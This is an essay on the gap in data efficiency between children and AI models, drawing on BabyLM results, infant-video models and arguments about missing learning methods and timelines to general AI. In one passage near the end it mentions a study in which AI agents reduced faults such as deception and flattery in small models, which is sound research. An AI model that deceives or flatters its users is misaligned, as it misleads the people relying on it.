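LeCun argues for counting bytes of sensory input instead of words. In his lectures he estimates that the two optic nerves have 2 million fibres, each carrying about one byte a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. The table extends his estimate to age 13, assuming 14 waking hours a day and four bytes per token.

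| What one counts | Child by age 13 | Machine | Machine ÷ child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 million | 27 trillion (Qwen3) | 270,000 |
| Hours of moving pictures | 66,000 | 1 million (V-JEPA 2) | 15 |
| Bytes | 480 trillion, through the eyes | 144 trillion, as text (Qwen3) | 0.3 |

Touch and hearing would raise the child's total further. LeCun concludes that text alone will not produce human-level AI, and that machines should learn how the world works mainly from video and other sensory data. One objection is that most visual data are redundant. He replies that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, because a learner can't predict one part of its data from another unless the two are related.

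However, a child who is born blind gets no visual data and still learns to talk, reason and do mathematics, so visual data can't make up for the trillions of words a child never hears. Comparing word counts is also misleading, because Qwen3 covers 119 languages and far more law, medicine and programming than any 13-year-old has learned. A fairer test is to give a model about as many words as a child hears and see whether it learns what the child learns.

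### Language models on a child's budget

Researchers have run this test every year since 2023 in a competition called the BabyLM challenge. Teams train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The organisers supply a collection of transcribed conversations, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, though teams may choose their own texts.

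The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) found best scores of 81% for models trained on 10 million words and 86% for models trained on 100 million. People score about 90% individually, and 96% when researchers pool their answers.

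So for basic grammar, most of the 270,000-fold gap disappears. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. A model evidently learns mostly other things from the extra trillions of words.

Models do much worse on constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from examples. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a child moves the second "is" to the front, although a rule that moved the first one would work for most of the simple sentences she hears. A small GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a set of such constructions and barely beat chance on forming questions. Training on 50 million words did not improve its score on questions. Children hear about that many words by age five, and several studies find that they process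 syntax much as adults do at that age.

The comparison also favours the models in one respect, because they typically go through their texts three to ten times, while a child hears each conversation once. Since 2025 the rules have limited teams to ten passes. But a model that learns only from text, unlike a child, can't see what a speaker is pointing at or ask what a word means.

Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training models on speech addressed to children. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of transcripts of such speech scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia. Wilcox et al. (2025), who organise the challenge, conclude that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles how people learn.

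Progress has been slow. In the 2025 challenge, none of the best Strict entries beat the strongest baseline, a version of the previous year's winner. Many teams tried ordering the texts from easy to hard, but changes to the network or its training objective worked better.

*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous AI research system that had produced the leading Strict-Small entry by September 2026. The entry averaged 42.25 across nine measures, against 41.80 for the best entry from another team. The weakest results were on tasks where a model has to use what a text describes. The ten models compared in the paper scored between 36 and 41 on everyday physical questions, where guessing would score 37.5, and between 17 and 29 on tracking where objects are after somebody moves them.

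Yang and colleagues suggest one reason for this. Suppose a story says a key was in a drawer and somebody then moved it to a box. A model can often predict the next word from the few words just before it, so training does little to teach it to use the earlier sentence about the move. The research system therefore hid more of the nearby words, so that the model had to use words from further back. The idea is sensible, but it raised the overall score by only 0.23 points over the previous version.

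Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on this amount of data also can't reliably learn a new task from examples in their input, as GPT-3 could. They cite evidence that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The low end of that range is about 19 times what a child hears by age 13, so a language model needs a great deal of data before it can learn quickly.

### Learning from a baby's camera

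Other researchers have trained models on what infants see. For one collection, SAYCam, three children wore head cameras for about two hours a week from the ages of 6 to 32 months. According to *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), this produced 472 hours of video, all from the children's homes. Two hours is about 2% of an infant's waking week, so a model trained on these recordings gets much less experience than the child did.

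Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, used a larger collection called BabyView, with 868 hours of video from 34 children. That is about three months of waking life for one child. Their model, BabyZWM, learns without labels in three steps:

1. It gets one complete frame and 10% of a second frame, taken between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds later.
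2. It predicts the whole second frame.
3. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of the pixels.

The few visible patches of the second frame are too sparse to show what things look like, so the model has to get that from the first frame. It uses the patches to work out how the camera and the objects have moved. Engineers can then extract information from the model by editing a patch. To find the outline of a dog, for example, they shift one patch on the dog's back and see which other pixels the model predicts will move with it. The model needs no labelled examples of outlines for this.

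BabyZWM judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy from two views of each scene, like those from a pair of eyes. It tracked motion in real videos about as well as systems trained on labels, and it rivalled some of those systems at outlining objects. A version that learned from 132 hours of one child's recordings did about as well on most tasks. This is strong evidence that basic physical vision does not require internet-sized datasets. But Aw and colleagues did not test object permanence, the knowledge that a dog behind a sofa still exists, and the model did not learn names for anything.

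Names are much harder for machines to learn. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of vision-language model on BabyView's pictures and speech, then tested whether they could match words and sentences to pictures. The models scored 53.6% and 50.5%, where guessing would score 50%. The same designs scored 66.5% and 61.9% after learning from a similar number of captioned photographs.

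The difference is that a caption describes its photograph, while a parent usually asks "where's the dog?" when the dog is out of sight. Lin and colleagues confirmed that this matters by shuffling the captions. The better model's score fell from 66.5% to 61.2% when three-quarters of the captions belonged to the wrong photographs, and to chance when all of them did. The researchers suggest that a model would do better if it could follow a speaker's gaze and pointing, or connect speech with things that happened a minute earlier.

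An earlier model learned to match some words with objects from 61 hours of one SAYCam child's recordings. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extends the method to all three children, with seven times as much transcribed data. Models can therefore learn some words from such recordings, but the signal is probably too weak for current methods to learn a whole vocabulary. Infants do learn one from this kind of input, and the gap between them and machines in this area has not narrowed.

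### Useful features from 10,000 pictures

*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) tests efficient coding as an explanation of how brains learn from little data. According to this much older theory, nerve cells convey as much information about the world as possible with limited resources. The paper's network has 11 layers. Each layer applies fixed filters that detect edges, then compresses the results into the combinations that vary most from picture to picture. It calculates these combinations directly from the statistics of its own input, so it needs no labels or backpropagation.

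In a test of the features, people saw a group of 24 pictures that either strongly activated one feature in the last layer or had the opposite effect. They then chose which of two further groups matched the first. They were correct 87% of the time for a network that had learned from 10,000 pictures, compared with 68% for an untrained network and 96% for one that had learned from about a million labelled pictures. When only the last layer had learned, they were correct 60% of the time, so the gain comes from learning at every level.

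This seems to conflict with Balestriero and LeCun's finding that the combinations of pixels that vary most are poor for recognition. The results probably differ because Passi and colleagues compress the outputs of edge filters, averaged over the picture, instead of raw pixels. They repeat this layer by layer, and the whole process removes much of the detail about brightness and position.

A network that started from these features needed fewer labelled pictures to learn categories than one that started from random weights, especially when there were few categories. After training on 1,000 pictures, it also predicted activity in the human visual cortex better, but this advantage had disappeared by 10,000. Passi and colleagues acknowledge that the network still needs labels to classify well. Its fixed edge filters also give it the kind of head start that a baby inherits.

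### When text is scarcer than computing power

For most of the history of language models, text was plentiful enough that only computing power limited training, but that is changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computing power spent on pretraining quadruples every year. If both trends lasted ten years, there would be about a third more text and a million times more computing power.

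Kim and colleagues therefore asked how well a model could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens if computing were free. The obvious approaches are to go through the text more often or to use a larger network. Both eventually made the model worse on new text, because it began to memorise its training data. The first remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step and so discourages memorising. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models kept improving, following the formula

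L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of weights in billions. A model with 300 million weights has a loss of about 3.60, one with 1.4 billion has 3.47, and even an infinitely large one would not get below 3.43.

The second remedy was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Each model might rely on different patterns in the text, so together they use more of those patterns. Three models with 300 million weights each did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. With an unlimited number of models and better settings, the predicted loss falls to 3.27, a perplexity equivalent to choosing between 26 equally likely tokens instead of 31.

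Kim and colleagues estimate that combining larger networks with averaging could match the best result of the standard method with 5.17 times less data. They also trained one small model to imitate eight, which kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so the finished model need not take much computing power to run. In a test on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) lowers the loss by a further 0.15 compared with an earlier method, which reduces perplexity by about 14%.

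A factor of five is small compared with the difference between a child's 100 million words and Qwen3's 27 trillion. But these gains came from fairly simple changes to a standard method, within a few years of researchers starting to treat data as the limit. They also show that computing power can partly replace data.

### Learning without forgetting

A person who learns French at 40 does not lose her English, but a neural network can easily lose old skills when it learns new ones, because the same weights store everything it has learned. Suppose a tiny network decides whether an animal is a dog by adding two weights, one for "has fur" and one for "barks", which both start at zero.

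1. It trains on dogs, which have fur and bark, with a target of 1. Both weights rise equally, to 0.5 each.
2. It then trains only on cats, which have fur and do not bark, with a target of 0. The weight for fur falls to 0, and the weight for barking stays at 0.5.
3. It now gives a dog a score of 0.5, although the cats taught it nothing false about dogs.

This is called catastrophic forgetting. Weights of 0 for fur and 1 for barking would give the right answer for both animals, and the network would have found those weights if its training had still included some dogs while it learned about cats.

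Mixing in old examples works in large models as well. Adam Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2024 that a language model trained further on new English text could match one retrained from scratch on everything, as long as 5% of the text in the mix was old and the step sizes followed a suitable schedule. They used 25% old text for a switch from English to German. This makes updates cheaper, but the company has to keep the old data and go on training with it.

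Another approach is to change fewer weights. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a language model new facts and measured how much its score fell on questions it could answer before. Ordinary training lowered the score by 89%. Training a small set of added weights lowered it by 71%. When they changed only the few memory slots most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. A loss of 11% would still be serious if it happened every time the model learned new facts.

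Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training a network to tell apart one pair of ImageNet categories after another. Its accuracy was 89% on an early pair and 77% on the 2,000th. Resetting a few little-used units from time to time prevented the decline.

Aw and colleagues trained one version of the single-child BabyZWM on the recordings only once, in order of the child's age, shuffling them only within periods of between five minutes and a day. It did about as well as the version trained on them in random order. Forgetting may be less of a problem when experience changes slowly and the same rooms and toys keep coming back.

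Most language models in use today do not update their weights from their conversations, and forgetting is only one reason. One set of weights serves millions of people, so something private that one user typed could turn up in another user's answer, and some users would teach the model harmful things on purpose. Any update might also change the model's behaviour in unrelated situations, so the company would have to repeat its safety tests. Companies instead release new versions from time to time, and in between they rely on the context, which is the text the model can use while it answers.

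A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, or roughly what a child hears in five weeks. A model can learn a lot from that much text, such as the conventions of a large program. But it loses what it learned when the context ends unless someone saves it, usually as written notes that the model can look up later. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's preferences, but much less well for skills that are hard to put into words.

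### How much the gap matters

Sutskever considers the gap fundamental. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are an even more extreme version of the first student.

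Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts that the gap is real but guesses that it doesn't matter. In Patel's early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he points out that a language model starts with random weights, whereas a brain starts with what evolution has given it. He therefore places pretraining between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime, and learning within a long context between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

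Sutskever had already considered whether evolution explains the gap. He finds this plausible for sight and movement, which evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and evolution cannot have prepared them for programming. He takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning.

That argument has some merit, but a student who takes up programming at 18 has 18 years of other learning to build on, so the fair comparison is with a model that has already been pretrained. Such a model can often learn to use an unfamiliar programming library from its manual. It is less clear that the model can become an expert at something new, as a student can with several months of practice.

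In a related objection, Patel asked Amodei why companies spend so much on practice environments that teach models to use particular software if models can learn so well within a context. Amodei answered that the aim is for models to generalise broadly, not to cover every skill. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text and did poorly on other kinds, and broad generalisation came only with the much wider range used for GPT-2. He expects the same to happen as companies train models with rewards on a wider range of tasks. He is a little less certain about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

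Others think the gap rules out general intelligence by definition. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. By that measure, a system that has learned many skills slowly is not very intelligent. Some critics add that scale can't make up for slow learning, because the world keeps changing and the system will always be out of date.

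In 2023, for example, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, beat a superhuman program in 14 of 15 games using a trick that another program had discovered. A human champion would probably have noticed the trick after a game or two, but the program's weights were fixed, so it kept losing to it.

However, the critics' argument proves less about what machines can achieve than it seems to. Machines that learn slowly have already contributed to new mathematics, which by definition was not in their training data. A model can also adapt to information in its context without changing its weights, which the Go program could not do. The argument does show that a high score on a fixed test is weak evidence that a system can handle a changed one.

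Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to the whole approach. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. He said they have no goal that would make one answer better than another, and are not surprised when events turn out differently. He thinks animals learn throughout their lives by trying things and seeing what follows, with no separate training phase. A machine that learned this way would need no special preparation for each job. Sutton expects such machines to eventually overtake language models, because they can keep learning from new experience when human text runs out.

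His description fits pretraining better than the later stages, where a model does get rewards that depend on its actions. Animals also imitate more than he allows. Zebra finches, for example, learn to sing by imitation. His point about learning throughout life is harder to answer, since models still do most of their learning before anyone uses them.

### When money can make up the difference

The definition of a general learning system sets no minimum learning speed, so inefficiency is a barrier only where a machine can't get enough data in time.

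Suppose a person can learn to stack supermarket shelves in 20 hours, and a robot needs 1,000 times as much practice, or 20,000 hours. A company with 1,000 robots that each practise for 20 hours a day would finish in one day, and it could then copy the weights to every robot it builds. People can't copy their skills this way, so each new employee has to start again. In general, if a task takes n hours of practice and c machines can each practise for r hours a day, learning takes n/(rc) days.

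If the task is to operate a machine of which only one exists, the person still needs 20 hours to learn it, but the robot needs 1,000 days. By then the factory may have replaced the machine. Buying more robots does not help, because only one can practise at a time. The company could pay for a simulation, but somebody would have to understand the machine well enough to simulate it.

Training data is plentiful in programming and mathematics, because a model can practise on as many automatically checked problems as the company can afford. It is also plentiful in games, because a program can play against itself. General text is neither as plentiful as this nor truly scarce. Its supply grows slowly, but methods like those of Kim and colleagues let models learn more from the same amount.

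Training data run out sooner for small languages. Bazin and colleagues describe a collection of texts for training child-like models in more than 45 languages. For the least documented languages, it has only about a million words each, which a child hears in less than two months. A model can make up part of the difference with what it has learned from other languages, as a bilingual adult would, but it can't learn words and idioms this way if no other language shares them.

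Movement and touch are harder for machines to learn today, though robots already at work could collect far more recordings. But a hospital that sees three patients a year with a rare disease can't collect more cases. Doctors manage by reasoning from general biology, and a model trained on the same textbooks can try to do the same.

Much ordinary work, like the one-of-a-kind machine, has to be learned from few examples. An office assistant has to learn what a particular manager means by "soon", which client not to phone before ten, and how these things change when the manager leaves. The examples also go out of date. Pretraining on more text can't supply them, so an AI system has to learn such details on the job, from its context or by updating its weights.

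## Intrinsic difficulty or an undiscovered method

Learning a job from a few examples is the part of the old gap that money does least to close. How long this part lasts depends on why it exists. The problem might be intrinsically difficult, so that any search for a solution would take a very long time. Engineers might know a method that would work but lack enough data and computing power. Or there might be an undiscovered method that they could build with the resources they already have.

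If an explanation of today's methods would have been enough for AI researchers in 1990 to close a gap, what they lacked was an undiscovered method. If today's computers and data would have been enough without any explanation, what they lacked was resources. Intrinsic difficulty concerns how hard the method was to discover, and whether anyone else would have taken just as long to discover it.

Nobody gets such parcels, so people have to look for signs while the gap is still open:

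- **Scarce resources.** Known methods already work on small versions of the problem, and results improve steadily as spending rises. When the resources arrive, several groups should succeed at about the same time with fairly old ideas.
- **An undiscovered method.** Known methods stop improving however much people spend, while something else, such as an animal, does the same job cheaply. When the idea comes, it should run on machines that people already own.
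- **Intrinsic difficulty.** Very different approaches get stuck in the same place, and each bit of progress costs more than the last. The best evidence would be a proof that no shortcut exists, but such proofs are rare.

The explanations can also be true together. A method may be undiscovered because finding it is hard for anyone, like finding the factors of a 600-digit number. A shortage of computing power can also keep a method undiscovered by limiting how many ideas people try.

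### Backpropagation before it paid

Backpropagation was once an undiscovered method. Leibniz used the chain rule in the 1670s, but Seppo Linnainmaa first published the procedure for applying it efficiently to long calculations in 1970. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made its use in neural networks widely known in 1986. A network trained with backpropagation won the ImageNet contest 26 years later, in 2012.

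An experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy comes close to testing whether the letter would help. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network to read handwritten digits, which took three days on a workstation. Karpathy rebuilt the network in 2022 and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds. He then added techniques invented since 1989, which cut its errors by about 60% on the same data, so a letter from 2022 would have helped a good deal.

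Training the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 took more than a million labelled photographs and about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A workstation doing a million operations a second would have needed some 16,000 years.

Researchers therefore mainly lacked resources, though they also lacked several smaller ideas. One sign of this was that the method already worked well in the 1990s on small problems such as reading digits. Most researchers gave up on neural networks anyway. They could see that progress had slowed, but they had no scaling laws from which to predict what a million times more computing power would do.

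Learning from unlabelled text followed a similar course. In 1951, Claude Shannon published experiments in which people guessed the next letter of an English text, so the idea of measuring knowledge by prediction is 67 years older than GPT-1. The transformer was new in 2017, but GPT-3 differed from GPT-1 mostly in scale.

The rest of the gap is harder to classify. Robot models improve steadily with more computing power, which suggests that they are limited by resources. Learning words from video recorded by a camera worn by a baby seems more likely to need an undiscovered method, because machines barely beat chance with the kind of input from which infants learn a vocabulary. But infants start with inherited circuits, so some of what the machines lack may be a good starting point rather than a way of learning.

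### Byrnes's case for a missing method

Steven Byrnes makes the fullest argument that general AI depends on an undiscovered method. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he begins with the cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks it is more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and evolution changed little between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and us. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any redesign of the brain.

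Nobody knows how this algorithm works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do. As a test, Byrnes proposes that a correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that can see, talk, reason and found companies. Existing simulations are only toy models, so he concludes that important facts about learning are still undiscovered.

Byrnes expects the missing method to change what engineers have to do. Today, getting AI to run a restaurant might involve collecting thousands of restaurant owners' emails or building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. A person can take over a restaurant without either. People also get much better at controlling an unfamiliar robot within a few hours, without anyone running a research project first. He thinks a machine with the right algorithm would learn in the same way.

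Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such a system from scratch, with at least a thousand times less computation than the language models of 2022 needed. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². Ten leading data-centre chips, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would finish in 23 days if they ran at full speed, which is close to the couple of weeks he expects. A gaming card at 10¹⁴ would need about six years, so training on one card in a couple of weeks would require an even more efficient algorithm. Byrnes bases his estimates on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he does not defend in the essay.

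In the most unusual part of his argument, Byrnes estimates that after the discovery, it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from a system clearly relevant to general AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes language models keep improving, the same step takes millions of person-years.

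The difference comes from imitation. A language model becomes useful early because it copies what people have written, but improving it beyond that level is hard. A brain-like system would have to learn from nothing, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, so it would look unimpressive until it was nearly finished. Byrnes compares this to the deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created one. He argues that once a system can reach human understanding without imitating people, running it faster, enlarging it and making more copies would make it far more capable than people. He estimates that the whole transition would take two years or less.

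One reader of the essay used Go to check this. AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, with less than three times as much computing. That supports a fast transition. But the reader also noted that Go programs in general took years to pass through the human range, and estimated that going from skilled play to a level far beyond any champion takes 30 to 300 times more computing.

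Another reader objected that evolution can only keep changes that are immediately useful, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts, perhaps 20, that each help on their own. Engineers who had found half of them would have a half-working system, and finding the rest could take a long time. Byrnes replied that a system missing important parts would not do anything that language models can't already do, so it would still count as unimpressive. Someone else suggested that engineers might discover the parts in a different order from evolution. A person who copies a steam engine piece by piece may get no movement until the last piece is in place, although the engine's inventors started with cruder engines that worked.

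The reply protects Byrnes's claim partly by how it defines "impressive", but it doesn't show that the last few parts are easy to find. The case for a missing method has an existence proof, so it is stronger than the case for a short transition of 30 person-years, which rests only on analogies.

### Four objections and how Byrnes answers them

Byrnes accepts that profitable technologies rarely arrive long after they become possible, which is a reason to doubt that a much better and very profitable AI method remains undiscovered. But he lists exceptions, including Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also notes that statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. The suitcase is a weak example because few people were looking for a better one, while the search for better AI methods is huge.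 Pearl's case is more relevant, since many statisticians had worked on the problem and the answer still turned out to be simple.

Others expect language models to reach superintelligence before any rival method gets started. Byrnes disagrees but doesn't argue the point in the essay, saying that the answer should become clear quite soon. A variant of the objection is that language models will discover the new method themselves. He thinks they will help as search engines and programming tools do, but won't become researchers in their own right. He adds that being wrong about this would matter little to him, because he is concerned with what the new method would do once it exists.

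A third reason for doubt is that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's algorithm. One reader therefore thought that if language models stall, general AI is probably not close. In *BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, an episode of the Brain Inspired podcast, Byrnes described a school of thought that the brain is so complicated that general AI is 100, 200 or 300 years away. His answer, summarised in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*, is that building a brain-like learner takes far less knowledge than understanding the brain. For example, an engineer can ignore the part of the brain that specifies which muscles to contract in order to vomit. He also notes that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012.

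This is a fair answer to the claim that the brain is too complicated. It explains the long failure less convincingly, because neuroscientists have also been trying to understand the cortex, the part Byrnes wants.

The last objection is that machine learning may already have the cortex's main tricks. A reader quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's claim that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The reader also noted that several designs quite unlike the transformer perform about as well, which suggests that design details matter less than scale. On this view, people overlook the simple core of intelligence because they already have it and expected something more elegant than a large network and a lot of data.

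Byrnes agrees that engineers already use several of the brain's methods, such as learning from rewards and from prediction errors, but he thinks the cortex does something else. He also points out that learning algorithms, such as transformers and the older recurrent networks, can differ greatly in how much they gain from the same computing power. Another reader replied that if many designs hit the same limit, the limit may come from the approach they share. The evidence on data efficiency supports both sides. Small models learn most English grammar from as many words as a child encounters, which suggests they have some of the right methods, but they don't learn what words refer to in the way children do.

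### Several missing ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also thinks current methods fall short, expects the remaining work to take much longer. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he says he believes general AI probably needs more ideas about intelligence as significant as gradient descent (training a network in small steps that reduce its error), search and probability distributions. Original thinkers find these ideas, often one at a time because each depends on the last. Hiring more engineers does little to speed this up, especially if most of them apply and vary existing ideas.

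He put the chance of general AI in the next 10 to 15 years at 3% to 10%, and his median at about 2075. He calls these numbers rough guesses, and suggests that a proper model might use Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for several events to happen in sequence. If each idea takes ten years to find on average, these are the chances of finding all of them within ten years:

| Missing ideas | Found one after another | Found in parallel |
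|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 26% | 40% |
| 3 | 8% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 10% |

The number of missing ideas matters most here, and nobody knows it. If someone thought each number from one to five was equally likely, their estimate would be 20% for ideas found in sequence, and nearly two-thirds of that would come from the possibility that only one idea is missing.

Benson-Tilsen also replies to several common arguments that general AI is near. One is that nothing stands in the way any more. He answers that a bridge doesn't stay up just because nothing prevents it from standing; somebody has to design it to stand. Another is that AI needs just one more ingredient, such as self-play, in which a program learns by competing with copies of itself. AlphaZero had self-play, he says, but children's play is far richer, so having one version of an ingredient doesn't guarantee having a powerful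 one. He also thinks people saw that language models were surprisingly capable but missed that many tasks need less general intelligence than they had supposed.

In a later dialogue with the researcher Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he says he thinks language models lack the ability to originate concepts, which he considers the real test of general AI. In his example, a child forms most of the concept of a chair herself and then attaches the word "chair" to it, whereas a language model takes the concept from text. He cites two signs of this lack: models perform poorly on new tasks, and they need far more data than people need.

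Demski accepts those weaknesses but doubts that they are fundamental. Companies have changed their methods twice when existing ones fell short, by training models on human feedback in 2022 and by rewarding correct reasoning in 2024. Demski cites the BabyLM results as evidence that better data efficiency is possible, and adds that larger models generally need fewer examples. Even if models have many unnoticed faults, researchers can fix them one by one, because they can try again after every failure.

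After the dialogue took place, AI produced major new mathematics, which is evidence against the stronger versions of Benson-Tilsen's view. It doesn't refute his argument about numbers of ideas, because a system could be very good at coming up with new proofs and still be unable to learn a new job as quickly as a person.

### What a long failure shows

People have searched for decades for a method that learns as efficiently as a brain. To see what their failure adds, suppose there are three equally likely possibilities: a searching field has a 50% chance per decade of finding the method, or a 10% chance, or a 1% chance. Four decades of failure leave these probabilities:

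| Chance of success per decade | Before the search | After four decades of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 4% |
| 10% | 33% | 39% |
| 1% | 33% | 57% |

The failure nearly rules out an easy method, but it provides little evidence about whether the method is hard or extremely hard. The overall chance of success in the next decade falls from 20% to 6%.

This assumes that every decade of searching was equally good. If computers were too slow for a serious search until the last of the four decades, only one decade of failure counts, and the chance of success in the next decade is 15%. So before drawing conclusions from a long failure, we need to know how many of the attempts could have succeeded. Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen both think that much AI research today is not aimed at the missing ideas, which would make the failure even less informative.

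In 2025, Byrnes argued that an answer can stay hidden for a long time and still be elegant once someone finds it. His best example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859, and there had been a million-dollar prize for a proof since 2000.

A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. It supports part of his argument, because 167 years of failure turned out to be very weak evidence about whether the next year would bring a proof. The difference was that AI had joined the search. The proof also counts against his expectation that AI would remain a research tool comparable to a search engine, and so makes it more plausible that AI could find a missing learning method.

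### AI systems as searchers

Finding a better learning method is a less well-defined problem than proving a theorem, and a proposed solution is harder to check. The Riemann hypothesis is a precise statement, and a computer can check every step of a proof. A researcher looking for a better learning method must first choose a measure of success. An idea that works in a small network may also fail in a large one, so testing it properly can require paying for a large training run.

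AI already does well where tests are easy to run and the target is clear. The automated research system that leads the small-data track of the BabyLM challenge is a direct example because it improves learning methods, though it leads by less than half a point. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues gave AI agents at Anthropic the similar task of reducing ten measurable faults in small models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

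Judging ideas without testing them is much harder for AI. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, luck alone moves a score by about five points in either direction, so the differences between models are uncertain. But there is no sign in these results that judgement is improving along with other abilities.

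Weak judgement makes a search expensive when tests cost a lot. Suppose one idea in 1,024 is right, and a judge compares ideas in pairs and keeps the winner of each pair. Four rounds leave 64 ideas to test. A judge who is right 77% of the time has a 35% chance of keeping the right idea, while one who is right 60% of the time has only a 13% chance. The difference matters a great deal if each test needs a ten-million-dollar training run, but hardly at all if each test costs a hundred dollars, because a company can then test all 1,024 ideas.

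AI researchers are therefore most likely to find learning methods that show benefits in small, quick experiments. A brain-like method might be one of these if Byrnes is right that it needs little compute. But it would be much harder to find if, as he also expects, it looks unimpressive until nearly every part is in place.

Opinions differ on how far automated research can go. *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* leaves open whether language models will overcome a certain class of failures. If they do, it predicts that AI research will be automated roughly as the companies plan. If they don't, it predicts that companies will organise huge numbers of agents into something like a research institution and still fail to automate AI research fully. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin (2026) that AI improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that general AI could easily be more than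 a decade away. But AI could help with this problem without automating everything, by finding one good idea among thousands of tests that people would never have had time to run.

### The lifetime anchor

A different way to forecast general AI avoids guessing about ideas and asks how much computation a human life contains. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, included this "lifetime anchor" in a long draft report in 2020. As Byrnes explains in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), the calculation starts with an estimate that a computer could match a brain with about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Growing up takes 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, so one upbringing comes to

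10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

In 2019 that would have cost about $10 million. DeepMind's program AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had already used a tenth as much.

Cotra multiplied the figure by about 1,000, because human technology is usually less efficient than its biological counterpart. She gave the result only 5% of the weight in her forecast, partly because neural networks already needed far more data than a person gets, and partly because companies could already afford 10²⁴ operations and nobody had produced general AI with them.

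Byrnes replied that nobody can run an algorithm that hasn't been discovered. If the brain learns in a fundamentally different way from today's networks, the amount of data those networks need shows little about it. Even if training a brain-like system would take few resources, that is no reason to expect that someone would have done it already. He also thought the factor of 1,000 counted the inefficiency of machines twice, since the estimate of 10¹⁵ already converts nerve cells into chip operations. The true factor might even be below one. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer to do so by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. Similarly, an engineer might replace 30 nerve cells that produce a steady rhythm with a single line of code.

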